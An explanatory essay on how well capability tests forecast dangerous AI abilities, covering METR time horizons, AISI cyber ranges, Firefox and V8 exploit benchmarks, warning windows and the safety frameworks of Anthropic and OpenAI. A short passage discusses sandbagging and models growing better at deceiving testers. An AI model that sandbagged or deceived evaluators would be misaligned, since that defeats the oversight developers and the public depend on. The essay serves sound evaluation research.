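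The researchers extrapolated the proxies through the post-training of a related OLMo model, to nearly twice the compute used in the fit. The average error was about 4% of the range the proxies covered. The proxies also tracked accuracy well at the checkpoints tested, so the method may help with forecasts of post-training, but this test did not include a forecast of a score.

The paper calls the solutions "expert-written", but AI models wrote the ones in its experiments. For an ability that no AI model has, people would have to write them. Following an expert is also easier than working alone, because the text returns to the correct solution after every token, whatever the model would have written. The researchers also used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, so if success depends on one idea near the beginning, these proxies could miss it.

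### Time horizons

Combining many all-or-nothing tasks of different difficulty can also produce a smooth curve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human time for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time, then finding where the curve crosses 50%.

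This measure can follow a steady trend even if performance on every task jumps suddenly. Suppose a test has ten tasks, which take a person 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and so on, doubling each time. Each new model always completes one more task than the previous model and always fails the rest.

| Model | Average score | Longest task it can do | Pass rate on the eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
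| 1 | 30% | 1 hour | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 2 hours | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 4 hours | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 8 hours | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | 16 hours | 100% |

Someone who tested only the eight-hour task would see three models fail completely and the fourth succeed completely. With the first three models' results on all the tasks, they could predict the fourth model's result, because in this example models learn the tasks in exact order of how long they take humans.

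Real tasks are less orderly, because some are harder or easier for AI than their human time suggests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a task is four times harder for AI than its human time suggests, models will reach it two doublings late, or about seven months. They will reach a task that is four times easier about seven months early. The trend can therefore predict well how many eight-hour tasks models will solve next year while predicting poorly whether they will solve any particular one.

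The 50% figure is also an average. A model with an eight-hour horizon might succeed on half of its attempts at every eight-hour task, or it might always solve half of those tasks and never solve the others. Someone interested in one dangerous task would need the model's pass rate on that task to know which is true of it.

The rate of doubling seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. At the November rate of doubling, an error of that size would move a forecast date by about four months.

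*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of tasks and reports similar results. It puts the doubling time at 4.8 months and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 38 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for the same model, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When AI time horizons double quickly, part of the reason may be that models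 have reached a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast based on the trend. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. By March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to the original forecast. The comparison is rough because they used new and harder tasks, but it suggests that one surprising result was a poor reason to abandon the trend.

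### What is getting harder to measure

The tasks are becoming a problem because the best models now solve most of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a human.

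New tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. METR added harder tasks in its November update, but models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization.

METR also added tasks that require judgement and can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon from checkable software tasks is weak evidence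 about when models will become good at them.

The gap may be large even within software and research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a separate index of AI capabilities, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The internal tasks are also messier. Naam found that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, so forecasters could not have corrected for it with a fixed ratio.

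## What step counts and success rates showed in tests of hacking ability

Time horizons average over many tasks, but two tests from early 2026 measured specific dangerous hacking abilities. Both compared Claude Opus 4.6, from February, with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. In the first, models attacked a simulated company network, and the testers counted how many of 32 steps they completed. In the second, models tried to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) for the Firefox web browser. Mythos Preview did far better on both tests, but the headline numbers require careful interpretation.

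### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers on four connected networks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model starts with no passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

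AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts by each model, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

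Ten attempts are too few to measure a completion rate well. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three completions about 11% of the time. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would finish at least three more attempts than the older one about 18% of the time. The doubling from three to six completions is therefore weak evidence on its own that the newer version was better. It probably was better, though, because it was also the first model to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

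The results also depend on the set-up. Models were still completing more steps as they approached the token limit, and AISI expects they would have done better with a higher limit. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

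### How many complete attacks an average implies

Someone who knew only that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps out of 32 might think it was halfway to a complete attack. To see what the average implies, suppose every step is equally hard, the model succeeds at each one with probability p, and a run ends at its first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

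and the share of runs that finish is p³². The table works backwards from the averages.

| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied share of complete attacks | Actual complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

On these assumptions, Mythos Preview failed at each step about half as often as Opus 4.6. This modest-looking improvement would double the share of attempts that complete the attack. Opus 4.6 should already have completed it in about two attempts out of ten.

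Its ten failures are consistent with a true completion rate of 22%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. An exact version of the 3/n rule allows a rate of up to 26%. Mythos Preview's three completions are also consistent with a rate of 46%. But both models finished less often than the calculation implies, as one would expect if a few steps, especially late ones, were much harder than the rest.

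The average number of steps completed is very weak evidence of how often a model completes the whole attack, unless the difficulty of the steps is known. All three of these made-up models average 16 steps.

| Difficulty of the steps | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model always fails step 17 | 16 | 0% |
| Every step is equally hard | 16 | 22% |
| The model fails step 1 half the time and never fails again | 16 | 50% |

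Now suppose that only step 17 is hard, and the model gets past it with probability q. It then averages 16 + 16q steps and completes a share q of its attacks. If q is zero, the model averages 16 steps and never finishes, like Opus 4.6. If q is 37.5%, it averages 22 steps and finishes between three and four attempts in ten, like Mythos Preview. This explanation fits the four numbers better than equally hard steps do, although the samples are too small to establish that it is right.

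If it is right, the average would have given little warning. Successive models could have averaged 16 steps whether they were getting much closer to passing step 17 or no closer at all. The points where runs stop would be more informative. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's chart of the range, which marks nine milestones between the first exploration and full takeover. If successive models all stopped just before the same milestone, testers could test that step separately, with many more attempts, to measure its pass rate.

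Agents can retry failed steps, so p is the chance that an agent gets past a step before its budget runs out. A larger budget can therefore raise the completion rate without any change in the model.

### Research projects with most steps done

The gap between steps completed and tasks finished is much larger for agents that carry out research. In the hardest set of complete projects in AstaBench, a collection of tests for such agents, an agent must design an experiment, write the code, run it and report the results. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the benchmark's original results. The agents completed up to about 70% of the steps on average, but even the best finished only about 3% of the projects.

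That is roughly what independent errors would produce. A typical project needs 10 to 15 steps. If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at each step, it will finish 2.8% of the 10-step projects and 0.5% of the 15-step ones.

Li and colleagues built an agent that did better in September 2026, satisfying 416 of 507 required items (82.1%) and fully completing four of 40 projects. The projects averaged 12.7 items. If items failed independently, the agent would be expected to complete about 8% of projects (0.821 to the power of 12.7), close to the actual 10%. By the same calculation, an agent that satisfied 90% of items would complete about a quarter of the projects, and one that satisfied 95% would complete about half. These forecasts are testable, but they assume that errors stay independent. Li and colleagues point out that one failure, such as a required model that won't load, can cause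 several items to fail together.

Two all-or-nothing tasks can have similar step completion rates but very different success rates. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps in AISI's range, almost the same share as the early AstaBench agents, but it finished 30% of its attempts, compared with their 3%. An AstaBench agent can miss one item and still get credit for later ones, so failures are spread across projects and nearly every project contains at least one. AISI's steps form a sequence, so a run that reaches the last few steps has already got past most of the points where it could fail.

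### Failing before the skill is needed

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The attempts showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it never reached the steps that required it.

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to separate these two kinds of failure. They place checkpoints throughout a security task and identify the one at which the agent first has what it needs to use the skill being tested. Their main task is meant to test whether the agent remembers a value. The agent has to find the value, complete a series of other actions and then use the value.

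In 15 attempts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded five times, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time. Nine of Flash's ten failures came before it had found the value it needed to remember. It found the value in the other six attempts and succeeded in five of them. Forgetting the value could therefore explain at most one failure, even though Flash's overall success rate made its memory seem poor.

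Judging from the records, Flash seemed to be using the wrong method to contact some of the services on the network. To test this, Shao and colleagues gave it a short message that cleared up the confusion without saying where the value was. For comparison, they gave it an equally long message with no useful information. They repeated the experiment on 92 new versions of the task and later ran it unchanged with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table leaves out a few pairs of runs that technical faults spoiled.

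| Model and message | Found the value | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, uninformative message | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, useful message | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, uninformative message | 98.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, useful message | 79.1% | 30.8% |

The message removed most of the older model's failures, which is good evidence that Shao and colleagues had found the cause. But it made the newer model less likely to find the value. The newer model usually failed later in the task. It nearly always found the value without help, but across all its valid runs it finished only 36% of those in which it had found the value. The study doesn't establish why.

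This is a serious problem for forecasting success from partial progress. With the uninformative message, the newer model reached the checkpoint far more often than the older one but finished the task less often, so tracking only that checkpoint would have shown strong progress. The result shows that a checkpoint that predicts success well for one model can predict it poorly for its successor. It may not apply to larger attacks, because the tasks are artificial and the agents worked under tight limits.

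Hints can reveal a similar problem in more realistic tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on eight simulated company networks. The model completed 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through a network after getting in, and 46.3% when the researchers gave it more specific hints. At least some of the original failures therefore came from not finding the right place to attack. However, the most detailed hints also named known flaws, so they replaced part of the skill as well as helping the model get to where it could use it.

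### Two Firefox exploits, then 181

The Firefox test began as part of a project to make the browser safer. Opus 4.6 had found many flaws, which Anthropic reported to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) then asked the model to turn those flaws into exploits, as they describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. They ran the test several hundred times at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice.

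A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. They did not give the number of attempts, but Anthropic did in the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model. Anthropic had turned the original experiment into a fixed test with five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 attempts. Each attempt scored 1 for full control, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for anything else.

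The percentages in the table come from the system card's charts, as transcribed in *Firefox 147*. The last column gives half credit for partial control.

| Model | Full control | Partial control | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 0.08 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 11.6% | 0.78 |

Opus 4.6 produced only two exploits, but it gained partial control in about 36 of 250 attempts. It was therefore much closer to success than the exploit count alone indicates, and clearly ahead of Sonnet 4.6. The jump to Mythos Preview is smaller when partial credit is counted, but still large. Mythos Preview had about 90 times as many full successes as Opus 4.6, and its average score was about ten times as high.

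A tester who made only 20 attempts would probably have seen no full successes from Opus 4.6. Ben Asher and colleagues made several hundred, so they could report that the model could already succeed fully, though rarely.

Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, because Mythos Preview kept arriving at those two regardless of which crash it started with. The 250 attempts were therefore more like repeated attempts at two problems than attempts at 250 separate ones. A model that learned to exploit just one of those flaws reliably could jump straight from almost no successes to a majority.

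To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic removed the two flaws and repeated the test. Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts. The equivalent figure on the original test was 84.0%, since the 72.4% counts only full control. Altogether, Mythos Preview could use four different flaws to gain full control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. An increase from one to four is still large, but much smaller than the increase from two to 181.

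Sonnet 4.6 did better when the two easiest flaws were removed from the test. After looking at a few records, Anthropic suggested that the model had recognized those flaws as promising but spent its attempts failing to exploit them, and that without them it explored others with more success. If so, its low score on the original test came partly from choosing flaws it couldn't exploit.

Both tests left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploit can do, along with other defences. The counts therefore measure one part of an attack on the complete browser.

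### Exploit tests with and without intermediate grades

Anthropic also reported results from a test with five levels of severity, from a simple crash to complete control of a program. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and recorded the worst crash it caused each time. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached one of the two lowest levels about 250 to 275 times and the third level once. Mythos Preview reached one of the two lowest levels 595 times, the third and fourth a few times, and the top level ten times.

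The counts at the low levels slightly more than doubled, while the count at the top level rose from zero to ten. Few attempts by any model ended at the middle levels, the natural place to look for a warning. Anyone who waited for many attempts to end at the third and fourth levels before expecting success on the fifth would have waited too long. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these abilities, and that the abilities "emerged" from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

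*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) compared models on three more tests. Only the first, ExploitBench, grades intermediate stages. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, software checks whether the model has achieved any of 16 capabilities, which the benchmark's designers group into five tiers.

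All the models could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and later models made some progress beyond that, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's internal sandbox, which it did in more than half the cases. It gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model gained full control with the same software and limits, though one did so with two flaws when it used a company's private software.

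If ExploitBench had graded only full control, Opus 4.6 and much weaker models would all have scored zero. Its intermediate grades distinguished Opus 4.6 from the weaker models, and they agree with the partial successes in the Firefox test. But ExploitBench appeared after Mythos Preview, so nobody could have used it to forecast that model's performance. Its grades also don't show how hard it is to get from one tier to the next.

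The second test, ExploitGym, uses 898 known flaws and grades each attempt as a pass or a fail. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. An attempt passes only if the model used the intended flaw. When any route to control counts, the figures are 226 and 36, so the apparent improvement shrinks from about tenfold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the test's designers said perhaps only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, which would mean that Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable flaws and Opus 4.6 on under 3%.

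The third test, SCONE-bench, measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, programs that control cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million from the 12 contracts in the updated version, and the next-best model took about $20 million. Money is a finer scale than pass or fail, but it does not measure stages of an attack. With only 12 contracts, the total can also jump when a model learns to exploit a single valuable one. Cheng and colleagues say Mythos Preview led mostly because it was the only model to exploit all 12.

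### What people had forecast

The clearest warning about exploits published before April 2026 came from Ben Asher and colleagues, who wrote on March 6 that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to "last very long". Their prediction came true within about a month, but they gave no date or expected success rate. They may also have had more evidence than the two exploits. By April 7, Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month, and several people worked on both reports.

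In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Both estimates came from a set of separate, narrower tasks, and AISI warns that a curve fitted to past results is not a prediction. Neither estimate included a date for the first complete attack on The Last Ones.

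Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above either trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The tasks were too easy to settle the question. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low token limit, so AISI could tell that it was above the trend but not by how much.

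In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined results from about 15 hacking benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have been expected in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Strict scoring can't easily explain the whole of this lead. Epoch AI found that much of the lead came from large jumps on four benchmarks. Epoch scored two of them, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges, by how far the model got, and the other two by complete successes. But the combined index includes tests that did not exist before April, so it measures how far the result departed from the trend but doesn't show what a forecaster could have calculated at the time.

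### Later models

Anthropic expected another developer to need six to 18 months to release a model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Just over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. In its later report, AISI gave the figure as three of ten, the same as for the first version of Mythos Preview.

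Whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview depends on the test and the version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at writing exploits. Both models scored near the maximum on several of the tests that first showed them level, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 across its hacking tests.

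By December 2026, OpenAI's models had gone well beyond the April result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

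A change from none to all 11 is far too large to be chance, unlike the change from zero to three completions in April. But the set-up made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

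The difference between the same two models looked less all-or-nothing on a wider set of problems. The security company Irregular tests models on FrontierCyber, a collection of attacks on real software and devices. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and solved 19 of 197 challenges at least once. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra improved on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

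## How much warning dangerous-capability tests can give

A warning is only useful if it leaves time to act. Developers may need months to build safeguards against misuse or improve their security, and defenders need time to fix the software that a new model could attack. How much time they get depends on the success rate at which testers raise a warning, the success rate that counts as dangerous, how fast models improve from the first to the second, and how often testers run the tests.

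The two levels and the speed of improvement determine the window, which is the time between reaching the warning level and reaching the dangerous one. Testing uses up part of it:

time to act = window − wait until the next test − time to run and interpret the test

### From 1% to 50%

Suppose testers raise a warning when a model succeeds at a harmful task 1% of the time, and the ability counts as dangerous at 50%. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of work, a model with a 50% time horizon of h completes a task of length T with probability

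success = 2^(−T/h)

The model succeeds half the time on a task as long as its horizon, a quarter of the time on one twice as long, and 1% of the time on one 6.6 times as long. For its success rate on a task to rise from 1% to 50%, the model's horizon therefore has to grow 6.6-fold, or about 2.7 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, that would take about 10 months, whether the task takes a person an hour or a month.

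Testers can get a longer window by looking for rarer successes, but the cost rises quickly.

| Success rate at the warning | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success | Months until the rate reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 6 |
| 1% | about 300 | 10 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 12 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 13 |

Lowering the warning level from a 1% success rate to 0.01% takes a hundred times as many attempts and gives 3.6 months more warning, the time the horizon takes to double. Gaining another doubling would require detecting a success rate of one in 100 million.

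If testers check every six months and need a month to run and interpret each round, a 10-month window leaves almost six months to act on average, but less than three if a model reaches the warning level just after a test. Progress also comes in jumps, as new models are released. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, and a jump of that size would use up most of the window at once.

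Some tests take longer than the window. In a RAND Corporation experiment, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The models didn't seem to help. CSET points out that it took almost a year from GPT-4's release to design and carry out trials of this kind. If testers waited until a model reached the warning level to begin such a study, they might finish after the ability had appeared.

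### Two trends that look alike

The 10-month figure assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling at a regular rate, which is nearly the same as assuming that the failure rate on each step keeps halving. Suppose instead that the success rate on each step rises by 5 percentage points every three months.

| Steps in the task | Success per step when 1% of attempts succeed | Success per step when 50% succeed | Window |
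|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 93% | 18 months |
| 30 | 86% | 98% | 7 months |
| 100 | 95.5% | 99.3% | 2 months |

The length of the task now makes a large difference. With tests every six months, there is about a 60% chance that no test would fall within the window for the 100-step task. In that case, testers would see a model that almost never succeeds, followed by one that usually does.

Early results may not show which trend is right. Suppose models get 80% of steps right at first and 90% six months later. Halfway through, the success rate was 85% if it is rising steadily, or 86% if the failure rate is halving every six months. A small test couldn't detect that difference, but for the 100-step task, the steady rise gives a window of about two months and the halving gives one of about 16 months.

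Accuracy can't rise steadily past 100%, so a shrinking failure rate is the better long-run assumption, and it also fits the scaling laws. But success on long tasks depends heavily on the last few percentage points before 100%, and testers have no data from that range until models reach it.

A lock-like task may have no window. If success depends on one missing idea, a model without the idea succeeds no more often than a guesser, while a model that has it may succeed nearly every time, so the success rate may never be between 1% and 50%. For example, a single result cut HAWK-256's security by 26 bits. Success by pure guessing is an exception because it is easy to forecast.

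### Whether people will see the danger coming

Andrew Ng is confident that tests will give enough warning of dangerous capabilities. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old told her three-year-old brother to lie about where she was hiding, in a whisper loud enough for Ng to hear. He expects AI's ability to deceive people to grow gradually too, which would leave "plenty of time" to spot problems if developers keep testing for them. He also points out that AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public, although it followed years of gradual improvement.

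Ng is probably right that most abilities develop gradually, but his conclusion also requires the window to be long, which gradual progress doesn't guarantee. Go is also a favourable example, because anyone could measure a program's progress by playing it against opponents of different strengths, and few harmful abilities have an existing scale like that.

Deception is an especially hard case. Ng caught his children because they were bad at deceiving him, and testers will also tend to notice the clumsy attempts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than in real use, among the abilities the company wants to study. OpenAI plans to find test methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. Without either measure, a model that became better at deception could look safer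 in tests.

Forecasters who were paying attention have a mixed record. CSET describes a series of forecasting competitions with real money at stake. Forecasts made in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but the next year's were much more accurate.

Boaz Barak raises a different doubt in Windows on Theory. Testers can follow gradual progress on a complex task if they can break it into simpler parts, but he writes that people may not know how to do this until someone has solved the task. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

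This objection is weaker for harms that people have already caused. Security experts know the usual stages of an attack on a company network, which is why AISI could divide one into 32 steps. The objection is much stronger for new kinds of attack, because nobody has a list of steps for an attack that hasn't been invented. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for new biological weapons, and OpenAI also has one for new cyberattack strategies.

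Some researchers make a more limited case for early warning. On several BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the right answer rose smoothly while accuracy jumped, which they take as a sign that the change inside the model was smooth too. A forecaster could then estimate where accuracy will jump by combining the smooth trend with facts about the task, such as the length of the answer and the number of steps.

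Critics reply that a smooth measure is not necessarily a better guide than an abrupt one to what changed inside a model. For example, when a network learns to copy repeated text, its internal workings change abruptly while its overall loss shows only a small bump. Defenders answer that the loss hardly moves because copying helps with only a small share of the text. On the BIG-Bench tasks, the smooth and abrupt measures came from the same questions, so a single underlying change probably explains both.

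The defenders have the better argument about those tasks, but it doesn't carry over easily to dangerous abilities. A tester can measure the probability that a model assigns to the right answer only if the task has one. It is unclear which text's probability a tester should measure to track a model's progress towards hiding its abilities from its developers.

Even if testers can see an ability improving, its effects may arrive suddenly. Suppose one attempt at an automated theft costs $1,000 and a success brings in $50,000. The attack loses money on average until it succeeds 2% of the time. Above that rate, it is worth repeating thousands of times, so a small rise in the success rate could cause a jump in the number of attacks. If testers set their warning at a 1% success rate, they would have less than four weeks before the attack becomes profitable, according to the horizon formula.

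The same can happen when a harmful plan needs several abilities. If one lags behind, testers have time to study the others. But the others keep improving, so the plan may work well as soon as the last ability arrives. Testers who know which ability is missing can track it, which makes this kind of jump easier to foresee than one that depends on an unknown idea.

### Safety margins at Anthropic

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do as models approach them. The history of earlier versions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how hard it is to put a number on a safety margin. Anthropic's original method included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. The buffer was meant to give warning while reaching the dangerous level would still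 take at least six times as much effective compute.

To use a buffer like that, testers have to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the number, explaining that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to support one. In a separate log of updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It said it might need quantitative predictions in the future, but considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. A buffer justified this way is less reliable where abilities are more likely to jump suddenly.

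The current policy uses an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, the sixfold buffer would last about 10 months. The October 2024 policy required full testing after every fourfold increase, which would take between seven and eight months. If a company combined the two rules, a model that narrowly passed one test could have only a 1.5-fold increase, or just over two months, left in the buffer by the next test.

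The 2024 policy also required testing after six months of post-training improvements. The limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It once finished a round of tests three days late because the team was improving its methods. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Testing more often doesn't help if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

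The current version, in force since July 2026, has no numerical margin and no fixed list of tests. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For some risks from models used only inside the company, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be well after the model gains the relevant ability.

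The policy sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and one for automated research. None is specifically about hacking. Models reach the research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. This threshold has no formal alert level below it yet, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

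Anthropic has also changed what happens after a warning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones to set the pace of development. Even so, a warning is less useful if the company receiving it is less likely to stop.

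### Alert levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical need them during development. For AI that improves AI, the High level also serves as an early warning. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety and security by then.

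OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has two alternative criteria. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than any human research scientist. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 speed, such as a new generation of models every four weeks, sustained for several months. A company that waited for the lagging indicator might build three or more generations before it could confirm that it had reached the threshold.

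OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether a model has reached a new level of dangerous capability. Before release, OpenAI runs quick proxy tests for the capability, with pass marks chosen in advance. If a model does well, experts investigate further, because a high score doesn't prove that it has the capability. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do. In some cases, it has assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

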